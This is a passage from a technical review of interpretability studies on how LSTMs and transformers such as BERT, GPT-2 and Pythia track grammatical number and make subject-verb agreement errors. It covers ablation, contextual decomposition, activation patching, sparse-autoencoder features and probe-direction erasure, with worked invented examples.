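Suppose that unit 988 has a value of −1.0 after a singular subject and −0.1 after a plural one (these values are invented). Setting it to zero changes it by 1.0 in singular sentences but only 0.1 in plural ones, so ablation makes the unit appear to encode only the singular. Measured from the midpoint, −0.55, the same unit contributes 0.45 towards the singular after a singular subject and 0.45 towards the plural after a plural one. A value near zero can signal the plural to the rest of the network, and setting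 the unit to zero would leave that signal in place.

The choice of baseline matters even more for gates. Fixing a forget gate at zero erases whatever the memory cell contained, so Lu and colleagues replaced activations with their average over all the test sentences. Averages have a drawback too, because a unit that is always near −1.0 or −0.1 can have an average of −0.55, a value it never takes in normal use.

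### What the attractor adds

To study errors, Lu and colleagues applied the same measurement to the noun between the subject and the verb. The subject's number favoured the correct verb in nearly every sentence, including those with attractors. The network gets a substantial minority of the sentences with attractors wrong, so the subject's number must have favoured the correct verb in nearly all of those errors too.

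A plural attractor pushed the network towards the wrong verb in 77% of sentences with singular subjects, and a singular attractor did so in 94% of those with plural subjects. Like the subject's influence, the attractor's travelled mainly through the upper memory cell, but it was usually smaller. A second noun that matched the subject in number helped the network choose the correct verb, although grammatically it should have made no difference.

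Lu and colleagues conclude that the attractor leaves the subject's contribution undiminished and adds an opposite one, which sometimes wins. They tested this by neutralising the main path from one noun at a time, which means replacing the new content that the noun offers to both layers' memory cells with average values:

| Subject | Other noun | Network unchanged | Other noun's path neutralised | Subject's path neutralised |
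|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Singular | Plural | 74% | 94% | 36% |
| Plural | Singular | 80% | 92% | 24% |
| Plural | Plural | 97% | 91% | 66% |

Neutralising the attractor cut errors from 26% to 6% for singular subjects and from 20% to 8% for plural ones. The intervention added nothing to the subject's signal. It also left the forget gates running, so any number they erased at the attractor stayed erased, apart from indirect effects of the altered lower layer on the upper one. Most of these errors therefore meet the test for an outweighed number set out at the start of this report. (The accuracies for the unchanged network are lower than those Lakretz and colleagues reported for the same network and types of sentence, and the paper does not explain why.)

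The claim that an attractor does not reduce the subject's contribution has weaker support. It rests largely on the main path's share of the positive contributions, which was the same with and without an attractor, but that share could stay the same even if the total shrank. The comparison was also between kinds of sentence, so it does not show whether the subject contributed less in the sentences the network got wrong.

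### Smaller contributions from the subject in errors

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) compares right and wrong predictions using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the difference between the network's scores for the two verbs and works backwards, dividing each value among the terms that produced it in proportion to their size. The final scores of the words and the network's built-in constants add up to the original difference.

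Across prepositional phrases, the subject usually had a larger score than the other noun when the network chose the right verb. When it chose the wrong one, the scores were closer and the subject's was smaller. Hao takes this as support for Giulianelli and colleagues' claim that many errors begin with a poor encoding of the subject.

This and Lu and colleagues' result can both be true, although they seem to conflict. An attractor may leave the subject's contribution unchanged on average, while some subjects contribute less than others for unrelated reasons. Errors would then occur when the subject's number is stored weakly enough for an attractor of ordinary strength to outweigh it.

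Hao's result does not prove that information about number was weaker in the errors. The scores must add up to less when the network prefers the wrong verb, so sorting by outcome makes a lower subject score likely. The scores also cover everything about a word, not just its number. The word "the" often scored as high as the nouns, though it has the same form before singulars and plurals.

One accidental finding does suggest that the start of the sentence matters. Hao's test sentences were originally all in lower case, and capitalising the first "the" raised accuracy across prepositional phrases from 65% to 84%, with the nouns unchanged. He suggests that "The" helps the network recognise the next noun as a likely subject. The network might then store that noun's number more strongly, but the capital could also change how later words affect the stored number.

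Other errors had little to do with either noun and came from a preference for one word form strong enough to override the subject's number. In clauses such as "the manager that the skater likes", the network often chose "like" when "likes" was correct, but never the reverse. Hao points out that "like" can also be a preposition, so it fits in places where a verb does not. Leaving out this verb raised accuracy from 90% to 94% in such clauses, and from 81% to 95% in sentences with two joined verbs. With the verb included, the subject's score in the clauses was higher than the other noun's even when the network made an error. This was no longer the case once the verb was left out.

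### Singular as the default

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) found that the LSTM's gates also contain general preferences. They used contextual decomposition, which splits every state of the network into a part that comes from a chosen word and a part that comes from everything else. The output layer then turns each part into a separate contribution to a verb's score.

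Gates and cells pass sums through nonlinear functions, so the effects of the separate inputs do not add up to their combined effect. For example, tanh(1.0 + 0.5) is 0.905, but tanh(1.0) and tanh(0.5) add up to 1.224. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The first input contributes 0.762 if it comes first and 0.905 − 0.462 = 0.443 if it comes second, for an average of 0.602. The second gets the remaining 0.303. The researcher must also decide which word gets credit when one word's content passes through a gate that another word controls. Jumelet and colleagues credit the word that supplied the content, so if a later word closes the forget gate on the subject's number, the subject's contribution shrinks.

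They then let the network choose the verb from the subject's contribution alone, or from the constants in the gates and the network's starting state, with no direct input from the words. The accuracies were:

| Example | Whole network | Subject only | Constants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
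| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 98.3% | 1.3% |

The constants favour the singular almost regardless of the sentence, so the network needs little support from the subject to predict a singular verb but needs positive evidence to predict a plural one. Jumelet and colleagues call the singular the network's default. Verb frequency does not explain this default, because the plural verbs in these tests occurred more than five times as often in the training text as the singular ones. The output layer has a constant that favours plural verbs, but in these tests the gates' effect in favour of the singular was stronger.

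The size of the default depends on how the analysis divides the credit. An earlier version always added the constants first, which gave them more credit. When that version excluded all interactions with the gate constants, the network chose the right verb in 14.3% of sentences like "The boy near the cars greets", compared with 60.5% under the revised rule. The default was singular in both versions.

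Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues found a singular default in their Italian networks as well. When they removed up to ten units, average accuracy for plural subjects with singular attractors fell to about 10%. Part of this fall could come from the attractor, which also favours the singular. Part could come from the ablation itself, since setting a unit that is active only for plurals to zero gives it the same value as after a singular subject. Better evidence for a default is that the networks did worse in this condition than with singular subjects and plural attractors, both before and after the ablation.

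A network's default number does not determine which errors it makes most often. The English network defaults to singular, yet it makes more errors on "The boy near the cars" than on "The boys near the car". It makes the most errors on "The boys near Pat", where the subject is plural but the default and the name are both singular.

### Lost or only outweighed

In the subject-only results, the subject's contribution usually favoured the right verb even when the network chose the wrong one. In sentences like "The boys near the car greet", it always favoured the plural, including in the 8% that the network got wrong. In sentences like "The boys near Pat greet", the network was wrong in 31.1% of cases, but the subject's contribution was wrong in only 1.7%. Even if all of those were among the network's errors, the subject favoured the right verb in at least 94% of the errors. The same lower limit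 holds for singular subjects with plural attractors if one excludes the output layer's preference for plural verbs.

According to Hao, probes could suggest that number had disappeared after the attractor because the two nouns' contributions cancel. As the earlier example with "keys" (+0.8) and "cabinet" (−1.3) showed, a classifier that receives only the total cannot distinguish a plural signal that was outweighed from one that was lost.

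Removing the contribution of "cabinet" distinguishes the two cases. The total rises to +0.8 if the network still holds the plural, and to zero if it has lost it, in which case the default would determine the verb. The default in the real network is singular, so a plural subject with little or no signal left should still get a singular verb when the attractor's contribution is removed. Lu and colleagues' network instead chose the plural verb in 92% of sentences with plural subjects after this removal. This is good evidence that the network keeps enough number information about most plural subjects to determine the verb.

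It does not show that they keep all of it. Contextual decomposition's accuracy scores measure only which verb a contribution favours, and a contribution can fall by half and still favour the right one. Measuring partial loss would require comparing the size of the subject's contribution before and after the attractor, separately for sentences the network gets right and wrong. None of these papers reports that comparison. The evidence also comes mostly from a single English LSTM and short template sentences, so it may not hold for errors in longer, natural text.

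### When number is spread out

Ablating one unit at a time can miss information that several units share, because the remaining units may compensate. In sentences without an attractor, removing any single unit did little harm, but removing all ten short-range units did much more. Testing every pair of units would take 844,350 ablations for each condition. Ranking units by their individual effects, as in the Italian study, requires far fewer ablations but can miss units that matter only in combination.

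Tracing paths doesn't require switching off any part of the network, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the distance between subject and verb. Lu and colleagues expect the main path's share to shrink further in longer sentences. At some length there may be no main path, even if the network still chooses the right verb.

The number of routes through a transformer quickly becomes too large to check them all. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, therefore searched greedily, keeping only the most influential position at each layer. In the sentences they illustrate, which have an object relative clause, the subject favoured the correct verb and the attractor opposed it, as in the LSTM. The word "that" could also favour one verb form. After a singular subject, its influence followed the same route as the subject's, as if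 BERT were treating it as a singular pronoun. This search can find strong routes like these, but it would miss number information that reaches the verb along many weak ones.

Contextual decomposition does not have this problem with the number of routes, but its rules become harder to justify when a network uses attention. In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) extended the method to an LSTM with one attention head and compared the results with those from an ordinary LSTM, in English and Dutch. The two kinds of network differed for plural subjects, where some attributions were reversed, with a plural subject getting more credit for a singular verb than a singular subject did.

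This might reflect how the networks process number, but the extension may also be the cause. It calculates a word's share of the attention weights by applying the usual formula to only that word's part of the attention scores. The formula always produces weights that add up to one, so the extension attributes evenly spread attention weights even to a word that contributed nothing to the scores.

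## Swapping activations between singular and plural sentences

Activation patching tests whether a transformer uses the number information in a particular hidden state when it predicts the verb. The experimenter copies that state from a plural sentence into the matching singular one and measures how much the verb prediction changes. Patching studies of agreement have so far averaged their results over all sentences, and the models probably get most of those right, so the evidence is about how models produce correct agreement rather than how they make errors.

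### One patch, step by step

In an invented example, a 12-layer model's log odds of "are" against "is" are −1.0 after "The key to the cabinets" and +3.0 after "The keys to the cabinets". It gets both right, with agreement margins of 1.0 and 3.0. The experimenter then does the following:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the hidden state at every word and layer.
2. Run the singular sentence again, but overwrite one state, say the one at "key" after layer 4, with the state from the same place in the plural sentence.
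3. Let the model compute the remaining layers as usual and record the new log odds.
4. Repeat for every other word and layer.

Suppose that the patch at "key" raises the log odds from −1.0 to +2.2. The agreement margin of the singular sentence falls from +1.0 to −2.2, so the patch has caused an agreement error. The two sentences were 4.0 apart, and the patch covers 3.2 of that, or 80%:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{base}}} = \frac{2.2 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.80$$

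Here $s$ is the log odds, the base is the sentence that receives the state, and the source is the one that supplies it.

The two sentences must have the same number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes) so that their positions line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which patches states between intact and damaged prompts, leaves out every pair of unequal length for this reason. An agreement study must also leave out any noun that is one token in the singular and two in the plural.

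Repeating the patch everywhere gives a map of layers by positions. The values here are again invented:

| After layer | The | key | to | the | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting vectors) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The architecture determines the results in the top and bottom rows. Replacing the starting vector of "key" is the same as changing the word, so it has the full effect. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the state at "cabinets", so patching that state has the full effect and patching any other has none. In the rows between, the effect moves from "key" to "cabinets" mostly between layers 4 and 8, so attention in layers 5 to 8 must do most of the copying. A little of the number information also passes through "to".

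A probe might still read the grammatical number perfectly at "key" after layer 12, even though the value there is low. The number has no effect in these upper layers because no later attention head can copy it to the end of the sentence.

The map also does not show whether the model makes an error. If the log odds for the two sentences were −1.2 and −0.2, only 1.0 apart, the model would choose "is" in both and get the plural one wrong. The map could still look the same, because each value is a share of the total difference. Studying errors therefore requires the unscaled log odds as well.

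### Causal mediation in GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) were the first to apply this idea broadly to agreement in transformers, in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, from 6 to 48 layers, as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet. They used templates to generate 300 sentences for each of six constructions. In some constructions the verb directly followed the subject, while in others one or two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause came between them.

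The paper uses causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. Here the cause is the subject's number, the outcome is the choice of verb, and each neuron (one coordinate of a layer's state) is a possible intermediate step. The total effect is the result of changing the subject in the sentence. A neuron's indirect effect is the result of activation patching, which keeps the sentence the same but gives that neuron the value it would have had with the other subject. Mediation analysis also defines a direct effect, the change that remains when the subject changes but the neuron keeps its old value. Finlayson and colleagues do not report direct effects, so their results show what a neuron can pass on but not how well the model would choose verbs without it.

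Their measure is the ratio $y$ of the wrong form's probability to the right form's, which equals $e^{-m}$ for an agreement margin $m$. The total effect is the relative change in this ratio when the subject changes number, and it simplifies to

$$\text{TE} = \frac{1}{y_{\text{sg}}\; y_{\text{pl}}} - 1 = e^{\,m_{\text{sg}} + m_{\text{pl}}} - 1$$

For the invented pair with margins of 1.0 and 3.0, the total effect is $e^4 - 1$, or about 54. Margins of −0.5 and 4.5 give the same total effect, even though the model makes an agreement error on one of those sentences. Because of the exponential, a few easy sentences can also dominate an average. If the margins add up to 4 in each of nine pairs and to 9 in a tenth, the average total effect is about 858, sixteen times the value for a typical pair.

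When the verb directly followed the subject, total effects ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, depending on the model. They were larger when adverbs came between the two, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming, and smaller when prepositional phrases or relative clauses did. Total effects did not increase with model size. In GPT-2 Medium, the only size for which the paper reports singular and plural subjects separately, the right verb had a bigger lead over the wrong one with plural subjects in every construction.

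### Two mechanisms or two positions

Finlayson and colleagues compared layers by averaging the indirect effects of the top 5% of neurons in each. When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects in GPT-2 kept growing up to the last layer. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero at the top. Transformer-XL behaved the same way. They conclude that these models have two agreement mechanisms, one of which works only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

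The paper does not state at which word the neurons were swapped. If it was at the subject, as the zeros at the top suggest, the architecture could produce much of this contrast even with only one mechanism. In "The key", the subject is also the last word before the verb, so its top-layer state directly determines the prediction. In "The key to the cabinets", the model predicts from "cabinets", and no attention head remains above the top layer to carry a change there from "key". The effect at "key" therefore has to fall to zero whatever the model does, which is why the invented map has the same shape.

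XLNet fits this explanation. Its effects followed a single pattern, approaching zero in the last layer for every construction. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that it developed one mechanism because it was trained to process words in many different orders. But XLNet also predicts each word from a separate position reserved for that word, so it never predicts the verb from the subject's position, even when the verb comes next.

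The upper-middle peak is more useful for locating number, because it means that GPT-2 still copies number out of the changed position in those layers. This agrees with *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, which found that attention moves the subject's number to the last word in a later layer. The height of the peak is harder to interpret because it averages only the top 5% of neurons. If two layers matter equally, the average is higher for the one where a few neurons carry most of the number information than for one where many neurons each carry a little.

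The same swap applied to attention heads gave no consistent pattern. Positive and negative effects nearly cancelled out, and Finlayson and colleagues suspect these effects were mostly noise. They compare this result with earlier work that found no simple link between attention weights and grammar. If they swapped the weights, a null result is unsurprising, because the weights show only which tokens a head draws on. Later studies, including *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), replace the head's whole output, which includes the information it copies.

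### Swapping number alone

A full hidden state contains much more than number. Replacing the state at "child" with the one at "children" also changes anything else that distinguishes the two words. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, therefore swapped smaller pieces. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few dozen "features" chosen from thousands:

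$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $z_i$ that is zero for most features, and $b$ is a constant. If feature 7 is strong on plural nouns and weak on singular ones, the experimenter can give it the strength it has in the other sentence and leave everything else unchanged. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M captured 80% to 90% of the variation in nearly all the vectors, so some information about grammatical number may lie in the variation they missed, which these patches do not change.

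When other words separated the subject from the verb, Pythia-70M moved number information from the subject to the last word before the verb, either directly or through the word immediately after the subject. Even in long relative clauses, all the important features were on the subject, the following "that" or the last word. This matches the route through "que" that Li and colleagues found in French. When the subject stood right before the verb, the model didn't need attention to move the number information, because the subject was itself the last word.

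The study also gives some independent support for Finlayson and colleagues' two mechanisms. One feature in the fifth of Pythia's six layers promotes plural verbs only when words come between the subject and the verb. Other features contribute with or without intervening words, so the mechanisms, if there are two, overlap.

### When the pieces add up to more than the whole

Solinsky and Pakhomov measured each feature's effect in both directions, using the formula for $R$ above. In relative-clause sentences, eight features of the subject's starting vector in Pythia-70M had noticeable effects. Giving the strongest one its singular value in a plural sentence moved the verb preference 64% of the way to the singular, while the reverse swap moved it only 21% of the way to the plural. The other seven had the same asymmetry.

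The paper takes this as evidence that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, much as the LSTM studies had found. Nearly all the number features it identified were strong on plurals and weak on singulars, which supports this reading. But the sizes of the effects suggest that the features also depend on one another. The eight effects towards the singular add up to 3.60, although the whole difference between the sentences is only 1. The eight effects towards the plural add up to 0.79. This pattern would be expected if a plural verb required several of the features at once, because removing any one would then have a large effect and adding one alone would have little.

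If either of two features were enough to produce a plural verb, one could make up for the loss of the other, as units may do in an LSTM. Later components can also respond to a patch, for example by copying more number information from elsewhere when one source fails. Patching in both directions, and patching groups of components as well as single ones, helps reveal such cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the main plural feature had a larger effect than removing it (0.69 versus 0.46 in the relative-clause sentences), so the relative size of the two effects differs between models.

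These features may matter for errors at the subject. In Pythia-70M, one feature was strongest on words for people, such as "men" and "babies", another on objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words about art, learning and religion. A noun outside these groups might have a weaker plural signal, which an attractor could outweigh more easily. Solinsky and Pakhomov did not compare nouns in this way.

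### Which verbs to measure

Comparing only "is" with "are" can pick up differences unrelated to number, since both words also introduce forms like "is running". Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore combined the log odds of 367 verb pairs. They gave less weight to verbs that were unlikely in the sentence and to patches that made verbs in general more or less likely.

That choice suits a study of correct agreement but excludes many errors. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and "shoot" 0.00005. By this report's definition, that is an agreement error, with a margin of −0.34. Such errors are common among improbable verbs, and the paper treats them as noise. They would rarely appear in text the model writes, but they show that it can get the number right for one verb and wrong for another in the same sentence. If the subject's number were missing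 from the last state, the model would also get frequent verbs wrong, so some of these errors probably arise where the model turns number into a particular verb form.

One feature in the fifth layer of Pythia-70M strongly promoted plural verbs when the experimenters set it high at the last word of sentences like "The man that the dog sees". In ordinary use, however, it followed the number of "dog" rather than "man". Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that the model does not use it for agreement with the main subject, and the paper presents the finding as a warning about method. But because the feature follows the other noun and favours plural verbs, it could cause an attraction error after "The man that the dogs see". Switching it off in sentences where the model chooses the wrong main verb would test this.

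### Faster approximations

A complete set of patches takes one run of the model for each one. The invented map needs 65 runs, and swapping every neuron in a layer of GPT-2 Small takes 768. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses a cheaper method, attribution patching, which estimates the effect from the gradient of the verb preference:

$$\Delta s \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}}) \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

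Here $a$ is the activation to be replaced. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a patch makes a large one, so the predicted and actual effects can differ. When the verb came right after the subject, Solinsky and Pakhomov's gradient search found only one plural feature on the subject. Full patching showed that two others, which they knew from different sentences, also had strong effects there. The gradient search missed important features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B too, so they tested every feature of the starting vectors by full patching (16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama).

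*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components without a source sentence, using the gradients that paraphrases of a sentence have in common. The paper notes that earlier studies found different components for the same task when they changed the contrasting sentence. On agreement sentences from BLiMP in GPT-2 Small, its ten highest-ranked attention heads accounted for more of the behaviour than those chosen by three versions of attribution patching. But the paper checks its rankings by patching between paired sentences, so the evaluation still uses a source sentence. Its main experiments also do not test how much the components for agreement change with the choice of source.

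### Replacing the state at the attractor

Most patching experiments on agreement replace the hidden state at the subject. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, instead replaced it at the attractor, such as "cabinet" in "The keys near the cabinet". They wanted to know whether the effect of a state can reverse during training. Their main test of this used a different task, in which a sentence mentions one name twice and another once, and the model should continue with the name mentioned once. Replacing the state at the repeated name improved the model's answers early in training but made them much worse later.

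Agreement showed no such reversal. Replacing the attractor's state with one from a matched control sentence raised the score by 0.020 at training step 256 (interval 0.018 to 0.023) and by 0.022 at the end of training (0.017 to 0.028). The score rose at every checkpoint tested, so the attractor's original state slightly hurt the correct verb throughout.

How slight the harm was depends on the unit of measurement, but the account of the agreement test omits the unit, the model and the layers. The paper uses log odds for the name task and probabilities for another task, on comparing years. In the invented error from the start of this report, "are" has a probability of 0.03 and "is" has 0.05. A gain of 0.02 in log odds would move the margin negligibly, from −0.51 to −0.49, but the same gain in the difference between the two probabilities would close the gap completely.

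The effect of 0.02 is more plausibly a difference in probability than in log odds. In "The keys near the cabinet", the attractor is the last word before the verb. If the control sentence is "The keys near the cabinets", the two have identical states at every earlier word, so replacing the whole state at the last word, at any layer, gives exactly the prediction for the control sentence. The patch then measures ordinary attraction, and changing the word would give the same number. In von der Malsburg and Padó's transformers, the average attraction effect after prepositional phrases ranged from 0.35 to 2.3 bits, or 0.24 to 1.6 in natural log odds. An effect of 0.02 in log odds would be less than a tenth of the smaller figure. However, the models and sentences were not the same, and the control sentences may have differed in some other way.

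In either unit, the result is weak evidence of how much the attractor contributes to errors. It is an average over all the test sentences, and Dahiya and Blondin do not report how many verbs changed from wrong to right. A gain of 1.0 in two sentences out of a hundred, with no change in the rest, would also average 0.02, and those two could include every error. A steady average also does not mean that the attractor had the same influence throughout training. If the scores are probabilities, the same 0.02 is a larger relative change early in training, when the model assigns a low probability to any particular verb.

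The paper's main experiments show that the source of the replacement matters too. In the name task with the 160-million-parameter Pythia, early in training, replacing the state at the repeated name with one from a matched sentence raised the log odds of the right name by 0.953. Replacing it with random numbers of the same overall size raised them by 0.920, so almost all of the improvement came from removing the original state, not from information in the new one. In a larger Pythia model, replacing the early MLP outputs with those from individual control sentences raised accuracy from 29.7% to 60.3%, but replacing them with an average raised it only to 46.7%. Dahiya and Blondin cite *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) for the point that results can depend on both the replacement and the measure. An agreement study could check for the same problem by also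 patching in a different noun with the same grammatical number, which should leave the verb unchanged if number is what matters.

### Patching a sentence that the model gets wrong

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* and *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, the sentence that receives a state is the singular or plural counterpart of the one that supplies it. Patching papers often call the receiving sentence "corrupted", which can wrongly suggest that it is an error. A model that reads "The key" and predicts "is" is correct, so using a state from "The keys" to change its prediction to "are" shows how number reaches the verb when agreement works.

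Locating an error requires a sentence that the model gets wrong and a source sentence that it gets right, with subjects of the same number. The choice of source determines which kinds of failure the swap can detect. Suppose that the model fails on "The keys to the cabinet usually" and succeeds on "The keys to the cabinets usually". In a left-to-right transformer, the states at "keys" are identical in both sentences, so swapping them cannot show whether the model stored the subject's number badly. Swapping the states at "usually" can show in which layers the number of "cabinet" reaches that word and shifts the prediction towards "is". Without the adverb, the sentences would differ only at their last word, and swapping the states there would have the same effect as replacing "cabinet" with "cabinets".

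To test whether the subject's number is stored too weakly, the experimenter needs a source sentence with a different subject. If the model succeeds on "The doors to the cabinet", the experimenter can transfer the number features of "doors" to "keys" and leave the rest of the meaning of "keys" in place. If "doors" has a stronger plural and the transfer corrects the verb, weak storage at "keys" probably contributed to the error. Giulianelli and colleagues chose how hard to push their LSTM's state towards the right number, whereas here the size of the push would come from a sentence that the model handles correctly. As a control, the experimenter can transfer number features from other nouns on which the model also fails, which should not correct the verb.

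Few studies of this kind exist, and the known examples concern other tasks. Finlayson and colleagues recommended in 2021 that researchers examine wrong predictions, but the later agreement studies described here did not do so. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) patched activations from runs that a model would get right into runs that it got wrong, on a task that requires recalling pairings from earlier in a prompt. In three model families, late attention layers restored the right answer and late MLPs corrupted it. In one condition, a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the errors. If agreement errors worked the same way, the subject's number would reach the verb's position and the late MLPs would override it.

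Results on other tasks were less encouraging. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched states from correct runs into incorrect ones on factual questions, and no layer or group of layers stood out as the place where the right answer could be restored. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) replaced states with those from a successful solution and reports that this destroyed accuracy, leaving a 3-billion-parameter model at 0.35 and a 7-billion-parameter model at 0.33. One reason may be that a state from a different text brings that text's content with it.

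That experiment used problems that the same model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, because it picks its words partly at random. Agreement tests have no such mix of successes and failures, since a model always gives the same probabilities after the same fragment. Activations can instead be copied from a different stage of the model's training. Dahiya and Blondin did this for the name task, copying the output of one attention head from the fully trained model into an early checkpoint that was reading the same sentence. The log odds of the right name rose by 0.583 in the 160-million-parameter model and by 0.752 in the 410-million-parameter one. Copying a control head with output of similar size changed the log odds by +0.013 and −0.351, respectively.

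For agreement, one could take an early Pythia checkpoint that predicts "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" and replace its hidden states with those from a later checkpoint that predicts "are". Both checkpoints would process the same sentence, so neither the subject's meaning nor the attractor could explain a switch to "are". The main risk is that the two checkpoints encode number differently. If the early checkpoint still predicted "is", the result would be hard to interpret, because it might be unable to use a plural that the later checkpoint had encoded correctly.

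## Erasing or reversing number in the hidden states

Instead of patching in a state from another sentence, researchers can edit a state directly by finding the direction that encodes number and removing or reversing it. If the model uses that direction to choose the verb form, removing it should reduce agreement accuracy to about chance, and reversing it should cause agreement errors. Most of the evidence from these edits comes from sentences that the model originally got right, but in one study of BERT they also corrected some of the model's own errors.

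### Removing or reflecting a direction

The direction usually comes from a linear probe, whose weights point from singular towards plural. Let $b$ be the weight vector scaled to length 1. The product $h \cdot b$ then measures how plural the state $h$ is, and the edit subtracts a multiple of it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot b)\,b$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the state's component along $b$ (a projection), and $\alpha = 2$ reverses the component's sign but keeps its size (a reflection). Values above 2 reverse the sign and make the component larger than it was originally.

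In an invented two-dimensional example, $b$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the state at "keys" is (2.0, 1.0), so $h \cdot b$ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0:

| Edit | $\alpha$ | New state | Along $b$ | At right angles to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Erase | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reverse | 2 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Reverse and exaggerate | 5 | (−4.0, −7.0) | −8.0 | 1.0 |

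The last column stays the same because the edit doesn't change anything unrelated to $b$. To correct LSTM states, Giulianelli and colleagues also moved them along a probe's weights, but only towards the right answer.

Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe may still detect number in the remaining directions. Iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020, therefore trains a probe, erases its direction, trains another probe on the edited states, and so on. The resulting directions are at right angles to each other, and the edit subtracts a multiple of each from the hidden state.

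Zero may not be a neutral value along $b$, as with the LSTM's number units, so the edit can replace $h \cdot b$ with $(h-\mu) \cdot b$, where $\mu$ is the average state. If plural states have a value of 2.0 along $b$ and singular states 1.0, with an average of 1.5, a reflection moves "keys" from 2.0 to 1.0, the value for singular states.

### Where BERT needs the number

Lasri and colleagues erased number from BERT, one layer at a time, while it chose verbs in Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences. They did this either at the subject or at the masked verb, the position where BERT has to fill in the missing word. For each layer, they repeated the erasure until a probe could no longer read number, which for nouns took between 17 and 70 of the 768 possible directions. Accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

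| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting vectors) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing as many random directions lowered performance by at most one point in any layer above the starting vectors. BERT therefore relies on grammatical number at the subject in the lower layers and at the masked verb in the top ones. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer from subject to verb between layers 3 and 8.

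Neither erasure did much harm at layer 8. A probe could already read number at the masked verb in that layer, and the erasure removed it, but BERT still chose the right form. The upper layers must have supplied number again from other positions. They may therefore correct an error that starts at a single position in these middle layers, but BERT can't recover as easily from an error at the masked verb in layer 10 or 11.

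Lasri and colleagues set selected attention weights to zero to find how number information travels from the subject to the verb. Blocking a single layer had almost no effect. Blocking the masked verb's attention to the subject in layers 6 to 10 lowered performance by about ten points, close to the maximum for this intervention. Blocking every word's attention to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points, with the greatest effect in layers 2 to 8. They take this difference as evidence that number information reaches the verb indirectly, through other words. The larger drop may also have another cause, because the second intervention stops the other words from getting any information from the subject but still lets them attend to any attractor.

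BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the number directions found on nouns had no effect at the masked verb, and erasing those found on verbs had no effect at the subject. In the lowest layer, a probe trained on verbs systematically predicted the wrong number for nouns. Lasri and colleagues suggest that words like "hit", which can be a singular noun or a plural verb, could explain this. The ending "-s" may also contribute, since it marks plural nouns but singular verbs.

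A probe trained on nouns and verbs together identified number perfectly at the masked verb, yet erasing the probe's directions there had little effect on BERT's choice of verb form. Someone who erased only those directions could wrongly conclude that BERT encoded number there but did not use it. The results are averages over sentences that BERT almost always gets right, so they show where correct agreement depends on number.

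### Reversing the subject's number

Reversal is a stricter test than erasure because accuracy should fall to nearly zero rather than to chance. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, applied it to BERT with sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy". They used eight directions found at the subject and an $\alpha$ of 5. When they reversed number at every word in layer 8, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. When they reversed it only at the subject, accuracy was still 57.5%.

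The effect of reversing the subject's number depended on whether another word also revealed that number. In "The author that the teachers admire", only "author" does, and reversing number at that word alone in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers", the singular verb "admires" also reveals it. There, reversing number at "author" had no effect, and neither did reversing it at both "author" and "admires".

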